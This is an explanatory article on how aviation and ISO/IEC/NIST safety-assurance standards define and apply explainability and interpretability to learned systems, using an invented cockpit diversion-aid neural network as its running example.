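# Explainability, interpretability and explainable AI in safety-assurance standards

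## How safety standards check software, and what changes when the software is learned

Explainability, interpretability and explainable artificial intelligence (AI) are related terms for how people understand what an AI system does and why. The terms began in computer science and now appear, with differing definitions, in the documents that authorities use to decide whether an aircraft system, a medical device, a car or an industrial machine may enter service.

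The disagreement matters because engineers now train some software instead of writing every rule it follows. In these learned systems, some or all of the behaviour comes from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the system until its outputs fit a body of data. The party that seeks approval (the applicant) must still convince an authority or assessor (the certifier) that the product is acceptably safe, but the established methods for doing so depend on somebody having written the rules down. Aviation has developed these methods in great detail, so it is a good place to see where they fail for learned systems.

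### Which rules bind

For large aeroplanes in the United States, the central legal provision is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, which requires, among other things, that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and never result from a single fault. The European Union's AI Act is also law, and it covers many industries.

Section 25.1309 sets an outcome but leaves the method open, so regulators publish guidance on means of compliance, which are ways of meeting a requirement that the certifier accepts. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes one such means and says the text lacks the force of law. An applicant may propose another. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), however, an applicant who chooses the published means must follow it in all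 applicable respects. Under *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the parallel guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), an applicant who prefers a different means must show an equivalent level of software safety and obtain the agency's approval.

Both agencies recognize the same industry standard, which RTCA publishes in the United States as DO-178C and EUROCAE publishes in Europe as ED-12C. The first version dates from 1981 and the current one from 2011, according to RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. No law requires its use, but the agencies' recognition makes it the usual way to get approval.

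International standards from bodies such as ISO and IEC are likewise binding where a law, a regulator or a contract requires them. When a subject is still developing, or members cannot yet agree on a full standard, ISO and IEC may instead publish a technical specification, which has a lower rank. ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, which defines explainability, is a technical specification.

Much of what regulators have written about AI is still in draft, and so generally not binding. EASA has proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. It published the proposal in November 2025, took comments until March 2026, and had not answered them by September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. On the industry side, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft process standard for aeronautical products that use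 AI.

An unfinished text can still govern a particular project. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers at aerospace manufacturers, describes how EASA applies objectives from its non-binding concept papers to individual applications through special conditions and similar instruments. A loosely worded definition in a draft can therefore cause problems for an applicant years before it becomes a rule.

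### From a requirement to a line of code

A cockpit aid could recommend a diversion airport when a flight cannot continue to its destination. It would use weather reports, the fuel on board and runway data for every airport within reach to put one airport at the top of a list, and the crew would make the decision. This example is invented, but it resembles a real system, FOR-DEC AI from Kairós Aeroespacial, which Ryan describes as helping crews compare options and identify uncertainty. We will first assume that programmers write the aid by hand.

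The approval process starts from the harm a failure could do. DO-178C has five software levels, also called design assurance levels, and each corresponds to a class of failure. The FAA defines the classes and sets a tolerable frequency for each.

| Level | Class of failure | Effect | Tolerable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in a billion or less |
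| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin; physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit |

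The diversion aid's level depends on how likely the crew is to catch its mistakes. If it recommends an airport whose runway is too short and the pilots notice at once from their own charts, the mistake only gives them a little extra work, which suggests level D. If they are short of time and fuel and have no independent check, the same mistake could do far more damage, so the level is higher.

The frequencies apply to failures of the whole system. Nobody can run a program for a billion hours to measure how often its logic is wrong, and Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) note in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that the statistical methods used for physical devices do not work for software. Exhaustive testing is also infeasible when a system has too many states. The FAA instead accepts development assurance, which requires disciplined work with evidence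 at each step. The required rigour increases with the severity of the possible harm.

That discipline depends on traceability. The applicant writes high-level requirements for the software, for example that the aid shall exclude any airport whose runway is too short for the aircraft's landing distance. From these come low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, such as comparing the runway length with the landing distance and removing the airport from the list if the runway is shorter. A programmer then turns each low-level requirement into source code. Links between the requirements and the code let a reviewer trace any requirement to the lines that implement it, and any line back to the requirement that justifies it. Engineers derive the tests from the requirements, so the tests can be traced in the same way.

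Structural coverage then measures how much of the code those tests exercised. One of its several grades, statement coverage, means that every statement ran at least once. This is a weak guarantee. Hayhurst and colleagues give a two-line program in which a single test runs every statement but misses an "or" typed in place of an "and".

Decision coverage is stricter and requires tests that make the whole decision come out true at least once and false at least once. If the aid excludes an airport when the runway is too short or the crosswind is too strong, a test with a short runway in calm air makes the decision true, and a test with a long runway in calm air makes it false. A program whose author forgot to include the crosswind would still pass both tests.

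Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes that gap by requiring tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. In this example, one more test, with a long runway and a strong crosswind, is enough. A larger decision with 36 inputs has about 69 billion combinations, which would take almost 22 years to run at 100 tests a second. MC/DC can need as few as 37 tests. Software at level C needs statement coverage, level B adds decision coverage, and level A adds MC/DC. NASA also lists MC/DC for the most critical software in spacecraft and, under the standard ISO 26262, in cars.

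Coverage is valuable because the tests come from the requirements, not the code. If a line of code never runs during the tests, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code does something that nobody asked for. If the tests exercise all the code, the certifier has some reason to believe that the program contains no unintended functions. This inference assumes that unintended functions would show up in the code.

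An assurance case makes such inferences explicit. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case, the best-known kind, as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. It has claims, evidence and arguments that connect the two. For the diversion aid, a claim might be that it never recommends a runway that is too short. The evidence would be test results and coverage figures, and the argument would consist of the reasons those results justify the word "never". DO-178C leaves most of this reasoning implicit in its list of objectives. Writing it down makes it easier to see which step a learned system removes.

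### Where the method fails for a neural network

A neural network could replace the hand-written program. It takes the weather, fuel and runway figures as inputs. Each unit in the network multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds up the products, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. After several layers of these units, the network produces a score for each airport. Training on past and simulated diversions adjusts the weights until the scores favour the airports labelled as right in the data. The engineers then freeze the weights and install the network.

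A reviewer who looks for the code that implements the requirement about short runways will find a brief loop that multiplies and adds. The loop contains nothing about runways and would be the same for a network trained to do something else. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, perhaps a hundred thousand of them, and no single weight corresponds to the runway requirement. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, consider it practically impossible to map such values to specific functions, and conclude that an applicant cannot meet the traceability objectives of DO-178C for the model.

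The chain also breaks at an earlier step. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, observe that when an application needs a neural network, engineers typically cannot refine its requirements into low-level ones at all. Nobody can write out, comparison by comparison, how to weigh a wet runway against forty minutes of spare fuel, which is part of why engineers train a network instead.

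A neural network with frozen weights performs fixed arithmetic, so identical inputs will ordinarily give identical outputs. The diversion network, for example, could give the same bad recommendation every time. Some accounts nevertheless attribute the problem with learned software to randomness. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) correctly points out that the requirements specify neither the training process nor the weights. But it also presents neural networks as a breach of the standard's assumption that the same input gives the same output, which is mistaken for a network with frozen weights. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the outputs as neither random nor unpredictable, and trace their logic to learned correlations rather than to requirements that people wrote.

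DO-178C has a category for files that change what a program does without changing its code, such as configuration tables. An applicant might classify a network's weights as such a file, but would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from its contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for small, simple sets of parameters and impossible for a large network.

Structural coverage fails in a different way, because it becomes too easy to achieve. An input to a conventional program takes only some of its many branches, but a network sends every input through the same arithmetic. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that each input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can give 100% coverage. Even the one real branch in the loop, the check for a negative total, will usually go both ways within a single run, since some units have positive totals and others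 negative. A single flight on a clear afternoon could therefore produce a perfect coverage report for the diversion network, even if the network ranked airports disastrously in fog. The applicant would have met the objective but could not infer "no unintended function" from it, because any unintended function would be in the weights, not in an unexecuted line of code.

Engineers can still test the network by presenting it with thousands of airports whose runways are too short and counting how often it recommends one. They can also put the runway rule in ordinary code that filters the list before the network ranks it, and approve that code by the usual methods. But they lack grounds for trusting the network in cases they haven't tested. In conventional software, the structure of the code helps provide those grounds.

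How much this matters depends on the software level. At level D, the objectives for low-level requirements and structural coverage do not apply. Dmitriev and colleagues use this to argue that a network can satisfy the current DO-178C at level D, provided that it is trained before installation and its weights never change in service. Their argument is persuasive, though it is based on an analysis of the text and not on an actual approval. An awkward consequence is that a certifier can accept a level D network that nobody understands, because level D does not require the detailed design of a conventional program either. Levels C and above do not allow this. A US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

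### Three readings of one requirement

Engineers often treat the missing warrant as a problem of "explainability". Dmitriev and colleagues call the traceability problem one aspect of a broader explainability challenge. This view leads naturally to a requirement that a learned system be explainable before it flies, but it is unclear what an applicant would have to do to comply.

Roughly, a system is explainable if people can understand the reasons for its behaviour. In one common sense, a model is interpretable if people can follow how it works from its own structure. Explainable AI is the field of research on making AI systems explainable, along with its methods for doing so.

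Suppose the diversion network ranks the farther of two airports first. A pilot who reads "the system must be explainable" will expect a reason on the display within seconds, perhaps that the crosswind at the nearer airport is over the limit. Checking such a feature means putting crews in a simulator and seeing whether they make better decisions with it.

An engineer working for the certifier may think the same sentence is about the model, and want to know how the network ranks airports in general, including in weather that no test has covered. No display will be enough for that, so the applicant might have to replace the network with something a person can follow, such as a table that adds points for runway length and subtracts them for wind.

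The applicant's staff may think of using an explainable AI tool. They would run it on the finished network, get a chart of the inputs that most affected the score, and put the chart in the file.

A system can satisfy any one of these readings without satisfying the others. The pilot's message could come from a few lines of ordinary code that compare wind and runway figures after the network has made its choice. The message would be true and useful but would reveal nothing about what the network computed. An engineer could work through the points table in an afternoon, which is too long for a crew with two minutes to decide. The chart might show that runway length mattered without showing whether a longer runway counted for or against an airport.

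EASA separates some of these needs by distinguishing explanations for engineers and auditors from explanations for end users. Other parties to the debate combine them. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the pilots' body ECA as calling systems unsuitable if their inputs, processing and decisions "cannot be understood or tracked". But an investigator with a complete log of every number inside the diversion network could track a decision from input to output and might still not understand it.

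## Explainability as a property of a system

ISO and IEC have published two definitions of explainability. The diversion aid could satisfy either one and fail the other, so an applicant needs to know which one a requirement refers to.

### Two definitions from one subcommittee

ISO/IEC (2022) gave the earlier definition in its vocabulary standard 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*: a system is explainable if it can "express important factors influencing the AI system results" in terms that people can understand. Orange's *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems* uses the same wording, as does a text on AI transparency from ITI (2022), a trade association for technology companies. ITI adds that the purpose is to explain why a system made its decision, without arguing that the decision was the best one.

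The later definition, in the technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), describes explainability as a property of an AI system which "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". The same subcommittee prepared both TS 6254 and 22989. TS 6254 takes several terms from 22989 and credits it each time, but the subcommittee wrote a new definition of explainability, which has no such credit.

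| | ISO/IEC 22989:2022 | ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What has the property | An AI system | An AI system |
| What the system must do | Express something | Enable people to comprehend something |
| What people learn about | Important factors behind its results | Reasons for its behaviour |
| Audience | Humans in general | A given human audience |
| Link to the actual decision | The factors must have influenced the results | Optional, because a reason may be a justification |

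The 2022 definition requires the system itself to express the factors behind its results. If the applicant replaces the network with the points table for runway length and wind, but the cockpit display shows only the final ranking, the aid expresses no factors and arguably fails. An engineer with the table can still work out exactly why one airport ranked first. For that engineer, the aid meets the 2025 definition, because ISO/IEC note that explainability methods can enable people to reach their own interpretations as well as produce explanations for them.

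Conversely, a display that lists "runway length, wind, fuel" beside every recommendation names important factors in plain words, which may be enough to meet the 2022 definition. But it fails the 2025 definition for the crew, because no pilot could tell from it why the farther airport came first.

Both definitions treat explainability as a property of the system, not of the model inside it, so a message from a few lines of ordinary code running beside the network counts toward it. ISO/IEC also include some analysis and visualization methods, in addition to explanations that the system itself gives. As a result, a network with frozen weights can become explainable to engineers when somebody invents a better analysis tool, although nothing on the aircraft has changed. Explainability in this sense depends on the people examining the system and their tools, as well as on the system itself.

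### Behaviour and its causes

The word "behaviour" in the 2025 definition covers more than "results" might suggest. ISO/IEC define it as any observable effect of a decision process, including a single decision, a preference between candidates, a relationship among several decisions, and statistical properties of all the system's decisions, including future ones. The diversion network's behaviour therefore includes how often it will recommend a short runway next winter. The certifier's engineer who worries about untested weather and the pilot who wants a reason for one recommendation are both asking about behaviour.

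The rest of the vocabulary describes how a decision comes about. In the diversion example, each airport within reach is a candidate, or outcome, and the top-ranked airport is the decision. The decision process is the set of steps and criteria that lead from the input to that choice. It may be implicit in a model, as it is in the network's weights. A factor is anything the process considers that can affect the decision, such as runway length. The colour of the aircraft isn't a factor, because the network never receives it.

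A cause is any circumstance that can lead to a given decision. It can be the value or absence of a factor, its interaction with another factor, or a missing criterion. For example, if the network has no criterion for airport closing times, that gap may cause it to recommend landing at a closed airport. A cause in this sense may have played no part in the decision under discussion, whereas in ordinary speech a cause is something that did bring about an effect.

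A local explanation describes how a model arrived at one prediction, while a global explanation describes how it determines its predictions in general. One of ISO/IEC's scenarios involves both. A judge deciding whether to use an automated tool that assesses bail risk in upcoming cases would benefit from a global explanation. Later, the judge wants to know how far to rely on the score in a particular case, and a global explanation may be little help.

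### A good reason that the system did not use

TS 6254 allows two kinds of reason, rationales and justifications. A rationale is the information, or the analysis of it, on which the system based its decision. A justification is information, or an analysis of it, that is enough to choose the decision from the possible outcomes. ISO/IEC state that a justification involves no assumption about what actually affected the decision process.

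Suppose an aircraft has only two airports within reach, and the crosswind at the nearer one exceeds the aircraft's limit. The network ranks the farther airport first, and the display reads "Crosswind at nearer airport exceeds limit". The message is a justification because it is true and, with only two candidates, enough to settle the choice.

Engineers then rerun the case with the wind set to zero, and the ranking stays the same. When they restore the wind and shorten the farther airport's runway in the input data to match the nearer one's, the ranking flips. Runway length is therefore the rationale, or part of it, for ranking the farther airport first, and the crosswind played no role.

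A justification depends on the alternatives. If ten airports were within reach, the same crosswind message would rule out one and leave eight others to compare with the recommended airport, so it would no longer justify the recommendation. But a rationale need not be sufficient, because ISO/IEC require it only to identify one or more causes that affected the process. "Runway length affected this ranking" is a rationale even if fuel and visibility also mattered and the statement alone would not be enough to choose an airport.

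The crosswind message is useful to the crew because they can check the wind report against the aircraft's limit. If both figures are right, the farther airport is the better choice, however the network reached its recommendation. But the message is misleading for the certifier. On another day, the farther airport may have the excessive crosswind, and the network may still recommend it for its long runway. Anyone who took the crosswind message to be the network's reason would expect it to avoid that airport.

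The two definitions differ most on whether a stated reason must have influenced the result. The crosswind had no influence, so the message fails the 2022 definition, but it can meet the 2025 definition, which accepts justifications as reasons. ISO/IEC made the requirement stricter about the audience but looser about the link to what the system did.

ISO/IEC defend some of this looseness on practical grounds. A developer can use an explanation of the system's inner workings, but an end user, such as a loan applicant, may find it incomprehensible. For that user, they write, an explanation can favour comprehension and control over faithfulness. Several paths may lead from input to output, and the explanation can pick out the inputs the user can change. This trade-off is reasonable, but it is milder than the crosswind case, because the inputs in ISO/IEC's example did influence the decision and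 the explanation only leaves others out. The definition of justification also permits reasons that had no influence at all.

Babic and Cohen (2024, *Minnesota Law Review*) object to making explainability a legal requirement, partly because current methods often cannot reveal the actual reasons behind an automated decision. The 2025 definition does not answer this objection, because it lets a system count as explainable even when those reasons stay hidden. The objection is weaker when the recipient can check the justification independently, as a pilot can check the wind, and stronger when people use the explanation to predict what the system will do next.

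ISO/IEC's objectives for explainability include helping people find the causes of an incorrect decision, ensure that a decision was taken for the right reasons, and become more confident in the system. The first two objectives require a rationale. A justification can serve the third, but it may also make people confident in a system that doesn't deserve it. The subcommittee was aware of this danger and listed excessive persuasion as a concern in an annex to a March 2025 draft of the specification.

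### What the display shows and what the pilot understands

TS 6254 defines an explanation as the result of expressing a rationale or justification in a way that people can understand, and an interpretation as the result of a person understanding an explanation. In the cockpit, the sentence on the display is the explanation, and the pilot's understanding of it is the interpretation.

An explanation and an interpretation can each exist without the other. If the crew never looks at the display, there is an explanation but no interpretation. An engineer who reads the points table and sees why the farther airport was chosen has an interpretation, although nobody has expressed anything to her. ISO/IEC allow for this second case in a note that interpretations may come directly from observation.

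The difference affects how an applicant would gather evidence. Engineers can check on a test bench that the right sentence appears for each input, but finding out whether pilots understand it requires showing them the display and questioning them. The applicant could ask what the aid would recommend if the wind dropped. Pilots who had read the crosswind message would probably answer "the nearer airport", and they would be wrong about the network even though they had understood the sentence.

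### Behavioural accuracy

TS 6254 uses the term "behavioural accuracy" for how adequately the system's actual decisions match the outcomes to which an explanation leads. This differs from simulatability, which is people's ability to apply the given criteria in their heads and obtain the output.

To measure it for the diversion aid, engineers could turn the crosswind message into a general rule: choose the airport with the weakest crosswind. They could then run the rule and the network on 1,000 past diversions. Suppose the two choose the same airport in 950 cases. The explanation would still be wrong despite the 95% agreement, because the network in this example ranks airports by runway length. The two agree on most days because large airports tend to have long runways, and many also have runways pointing in several directions, so one of them usually lies close to the wind.

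The 50 disagreements would include the cases that matter most, such as a large airport whose only open runway lies across a strong wind. An explanation can have high behavioural accuracy without being faithful, that is, without matching what produced the output. Conversely, a true but partial rationale, such as "runway length affected the ranking", may lead a reader to the wrong airport fairly often.

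The definition of behavioural accuracy includes no formula or pass mark. An applicant who reports a figure has to say which cases it is based on, and a certifier would want to see the disagreements as well as the average.

### Closed boxes and opaque boxes

People often call a learned system a "black box". ISO/IEC keep the phrase but attach it to two separate terms, "closed box" and "opaque box". A closed box is a system or model from which a program can obtain only the outputs. An opaque box is a system or model that lacks intrinsic interpretability, so its criteria and decision process cannot be understood from its structure or content.

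Systems are often both closed and opaque, which may be why people confuse the two properties. If a supplier sells the points table as a sealed unit and refuses to disclose its contents, the aid is a closed box, but anyone who opened it could follow the table. If the supplier instead sells the neural network and discloses every weight, the aid is open but opaque. ISO/IEC observe that a decision process held in millions of parameters is not usually intelligible, even to someone with full access to them.

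A certifier can often deal with a closed box by making disclosure a condition of approval, but disclosure does not make an opaque box intelligible. If a requirement forbids "black boxes" without specifying which kind, an applicant could deliver a file of a hundred thousand weights and claim to have complied.

### An audience of one

The definition sets no minimum size for "a given human audience". Suppose the engineer who built the diversion network can, after three weeks with her analysis tools, give the rationale for any ranking it produces, and nobody else can. The system is then explainable to an audience of one. The definition doesn't require the audience to include the crew, the certifier or anyone at risk, and it sets no time limit. If the engineer leaves the company, the system may stop being explainable to anyone, even though its weights haven't changed.

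The definition is still useful, but the claim "the system is explainable" is incomplete until someone specifies the audience, much as "the bridge is strong enough" is incomplete until someone states the load. ISO/IEC expect users to supply this detail. They write that the appropriate way to achieve explainability depends on the context and the stakeholders, and they list the audience's expertise among the properties of an explanation need. If a requirement omits the audience, the applicant can choose whichever one is easiest to satisfy.

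### Reasons that are wrong

A person can understand a system's reasons and find them bad. Suppose the network learned to favour busy airports because most of the diversions in its training data took place in clear weather and ended at busy airports, and it still favours them in fog. If engineers fully understand this, the network is explainable to them but unsafe. Neither ISO/IEC definition rules this out. ITI makes the same point about the 2022 definition when it says that an explanation need not show the decision to be optimal.

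Suppose instead that the reason is false: the display again reports an excessive crosswind at the nearer airport, but the wind reading is six hours old and the air there is now calm. The network still chose by runway length, so the message is not a rationale. ISO/IEC's definition of a justification doesn't mention truth, but a false statement about the wind is hardly sufficient for choosing an airport. If so, the message is not a justification either, the crew has comprehended no reason, and the system does not meet the 2025 definition.

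The pilots would not notice whether the wind reading was fresh or stale, and on a questionnaire they would all report that they had understood why the aid recommended the farther airport. An applicant who measures explainability by asking users whether they feel informed would get the same excellent score in both cases, so the applicant has to test users' comprehension against the facts.

### An umbrella word in a guidance document

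The introduction to TS 6254 acknowledges the field's "terminological inconsistency" and adopts "explainability" as an umbrella term. ISO/IEC add that some circles call the same concept "interpretability" and use "explainability" for something else, a distinction the specification does not make. Its title nevertheless contains both words. Tracked changes in the March 2025 draft show that the subcommittee inserted "interpretability" after "explainability".

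ISO/IEC use "explainability" as an umbrella term because they want to help people comply with regulatory requirements whichever label a regulator has used, and a single catalogue of methods is convenient for that. However, an applicant may treat the labels as interchangeable when the regulator did not. If a certifier requires an "interpretable" model and means one whose structure a person can follow, a chart produced by analysing a trained neural network will not satisfy the requirement, even though TS 6254 covers this kind of analysis under explainability.

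Explainability does not include AI literacy, so a course that teaches pilots how to read the display falls outside it, however much the course helps them comprehend. It also excludes transparency, the communication of appropriate information about a system, which ISO/IEC (2025) cover in a separate standard, ISO/IEC 12792. For example, a data sheet stating that the diversion network's training data contained few tropical airports would provide transparency. An airline in Singapore could learn from it to be careful, but not why the network produced any particular ranking. BSI, the UK's national standards body, mixes the two terms in public when it introduces TS 6254 under the name "Making AI Systems Decision-Making Transparent" and describes it as guidance on explainable AI.

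TS 6254 is guidance. According to its scope statement, it describes approaches and methods and advises on where they apply, and its list of approaches is not exhaustive. An applicant's claim to have followed it therefore tells a certifier very little, because two applicants could both follow it and still explain their systems to different audiences, with different kinds of reasons and different levels of accuracy.

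The older definition has the higher rank because ISO/IEC 22989 is a full international standard. Its European edition, ISO/IEC (2023), repeats the text unchanged and required national bodies to withdraw conflicting standards by December 2023. A draft amendment that ISO/IEC put to a vote in late 2025 adds terms for generative AI but leaves the standard's trustworthiness terms, including explainability, unchanged. A contract that uses the vocabulary of 22989 would therefore not count the crosswind message as an explanation, while one that uses TS 6254 could.

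A certifier can avoid the problem by using the vocabulary of TS 6254 to write a requirement that an applicant could fail. A requirement for the diversion aid might read: "For each recommendation, the display shall identify a factor whose change would have altered the ranking, and nine out of ten line pilots shall correctly predict the effect of that change within ten seconds." The numbers are invented, but the requirement specifies the audience, the behaviour and the time available, and it calls for a rationale. The crosswind message would fail because setting the wind to zero left the ranking unchanged.

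## Interpretability and its competing meanings

In TS 6254, ISO/IEC use "explainability" to cover what others call "interpretability". Elsewhere, "interpretability" has four meanings. It can refer to people's ability to follow a model from its structure, what an output means to the person using it, a person's ability to understand the system, or research into what a trained network computes internally. The diversion aid could be interpretable in one of these senses but not in another.

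### A model that people can follow

In TS 6254, a model that people can understand from its own structure, such as the points table, has intrinsic interpretability.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 for using such models in high-stakes decisions, defines them differently. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) reports that she defines an interpretable model as one whose form is restricted, either to make it "useful to someone" or to keep it consistent with what people know about the subject. One such restriction is monotonicity, which means the output can move in only one direction as an input grows. For example, engineers could build the diversion network so that a longer runway never lowers an airport's score.

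That network would meet Rudin's definition but lack intrinsic interpretability, because nobody could make sense of its hundred thousand weights. The phrase "useful to someone" is even looser, since it fits almost any model worth building. Her argument is stricter. As Broniatowski presents it, she wants simple models because data scientists, at least, may understand how they work inside.

Rudin calls a black-box model "explainable" when someone builds a second model afterwards to explain it. Many researchers don't separate "interpretable" and "explainable" this way. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz et al., 2022) lists six papers that treat the two words as equivalent and eight that distinguish them. It places one author, Zachary Lipton, in both groups.

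### What an output means to its user

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, defines interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". This definition has little to do with a model's structure. The chapter defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation". According to NIST, explainability can answer how a system made a decision, while interpretability can answer why it did so and what the decision means to the user.

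The distinction between explanation and interpretation goes back to Broniatowski's report, which NIST published as NISTIR 8367. He illustrates it with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

Broniatowski bases the distinction on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of how people use information. According to the theory, people store information at several levels of detail at once, from a verbatim representation that keeps the exact details to a gist that keeps the essential meaning. They prefer to decide using the least precise gist that still distinguishes their options.

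One of his examples concerns programs that detect malicious online accounts. One program is right 52.4% of the time and another 26.7%. A novice would prefer the first. An expert who knows that the two classes are equally common would get the right gist from the same numbers. The first program is hardly better than a coin toss, while the second is useful because reversing its answers would make it right 73.3% of the time.

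The theory also holds that people form gist and verbatim representations in parallel instead of deriving one from the other. If so, a more detailed account of a mechanism won't necessarily help people understand what the output means, and a system needs separate evidence for each property.

Broniatowski's medical example shows how much explanation and interpretation can differ. A model estimates a 5% to 10% chance that a patient's infection is bacterial. The system's explanation lists the weight of each symptom and adds up the results. The interpretation it gives the doctor is that antibiotics are very unlikely to help, may have unpleasant side effects and could harm others by promoting resistance. This interpretation contains nothing about the model and would suit any other model that gave the same estimate. A system can therefore be fully interpretable in NIST's sense even when its model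 is opaque.

NIST's wording is less clear than the examples. The sentence "runway length raised the farther airport's score" describes a mechanism, so it falls under NIST's definition of explainability. But it also describes why a system made a particular recommendation, which NIST advises developers to do to address risks to interpretability. Broniatowski treats an explanation as a representation in somebody's mind, and an earlier NIST draft (2021) likewise classed both properties under how people perceive a system. The framework's 2023 definition requires only "a representation", which an applicant could take to mean a diagram that nobody has understood.

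There is little direct evidence for the distinction. Broniatowski draws on decades of research into gist and verbatim memory, but cites only preliminary data on interpretation and explanation of model outputs. In *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (2025), Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues write that nobody had yet evaluated the two properties systematically. They plan to test medical students and doctors who must decide whether to prescribe antibiotics. Some will receive exact details of a simple model, others will receive its gist in clinical or computing terms, and a control group will see no model.

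One planned measure is how often participants agree with the model, which assumes that people agree more with a model they can interpret. This is a poor measure for safety purposes, because a crew that followed every bad recommendation would get a perfect score. The assumption also conflicts with the team's prediction that people who miss the gist will defer to the model even when it is wrong.

NIST's definitions may change. NIST lists guidance on explainability and interpretability among the work it still has to do, and in December 2026 it released a draft successor to the framework for public comment (NIST, 2026).

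### A person's ability

Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, find that the people who write AI standards do not agree on what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean, so they offer their own definitions. They define interpretability as "the human cognitive ability to inherently understand the functioning of an AI system", where "functioning" means the relation between the system's inputs and what it has learned to compute. Explainability is the ability to communicate insight into those inner workings.

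On this definition, interpretability is a property of people and varies between them. An engineer may have it for the diversion aid while the pilot does not. A week's course on the points table would increase the pilot's interpretability without any change to the model or the display. ISO/IEC would instead count the course as AI literacy. A certifier who approves equipment cannot approve its users' understanding, but aviation authorities also license pilots, so a training syllabus could include an interpretability requirement.

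Interpretability in NIST's sense also depends on the person, but it concerns understanding what an output means. A pilot may know exactly what a ranking means for the flight without knowing how the network produced it.

### How the words trade places

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internals of a trained network to find the steps by which it turns inputs into outputs. NIST would call the result explainability, because it describes a mechanism. Much of the machine learning field and NIST therefore use the two words in nearly opposite ways.

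| What the applicant supplies | Common name in machine learning | NIST's name |
|---|---|---|
| An account of the internal steps that produce a ranking | Mechanistic interpretability | Explainability |
| A points table that replaces the network and that engineers can follow | Intrinsic interpretability | Explainability |
| A sentence telling the crew what the ranking means for their flight | Explanation | Interpretability |

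"Interpretable" demands more of the model than "explainable" in Rudin's vocabulary, but less in NIST's. If a contract required the diversion aid to be "interpretable", an applicant who follows NIST could keep the network and add a sentence to the display, while an engineer who follows Rudin would expect the applicant to replace the network. If the contract said "explainable" instead, the applicant would have to describe the mechanism, while the engineer could accept a second model that roughly imitates the network.

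### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

People who agree that interpretability is a property of the model may still disagree about which models have it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three properties they may have in mind.

A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole of it at once. In practice, this means the person can work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters in a reasonable time. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency means that people understand the training procedure well enough to know, for example, that it will arrive at a single solution.

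Decision trees and linear models are the usual examples of interpretable models. A decision tree consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the crosswind exceeds 20 knots. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds the result. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products. Either could score airports for the diversion aid.

| | Tree with three levels of questions | Tree with 10,000 leaves | Linear model with 2,000 inputs |
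|---|---|---|---|
| Size | At most 7 questions | 9,999 questions | 2,000 weights |
| Work needed for one score | At most 3 questions | 13 or 14 questions, if the tree is balanced | 2,000 multiplications |
| Simulatability | Yes | For one score, but not for the whole tree | No |
| Decomposability | If the inputs are meaningful | If the inputs are meaningful, though many thresholds will seem arbitrary | Partly, because a weight's meaning depends on the other inputs |
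| Algorithmic transparency | Depends on the training method | Depends on the training method | Yes, with enough data |

The large tree shows why Lipton distinguishes a model's size from the work needed to get one output. At ten seconds a question, an engineer could trace one airport's score in a little over two minutes, but reading the whole tree would take nearly 28 hours. The tree gives an exact local explanation of every score, but no global explanation that a person could hold in mind. A certifier could still use a short program to search all the leaves and establish for certain whether any accept a runway that is too short.

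The linear model offers no such shortcut because each score uses every weight, so calculating one at the same pace would take about five and a half hours. Lipton warns that the weights can also be fragile, although they look easier to read because each gives the effect of one input when the others stay the same. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The diversion model's 2,000 inputs might include wind readings taken a minute apart. The weight for one reading would then give the effect of changing that reading alone, which never happens in real weather.

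Linear models do best on algorithmic transparency. Lipton notes that their training provably reaches a unique solution. This holds only with enough data. If a model has 2,000 weights and only 1,500 training examples, infinitely many sets of weights could fit the data equally well, and the engineers would need an extra rule to choose among them.

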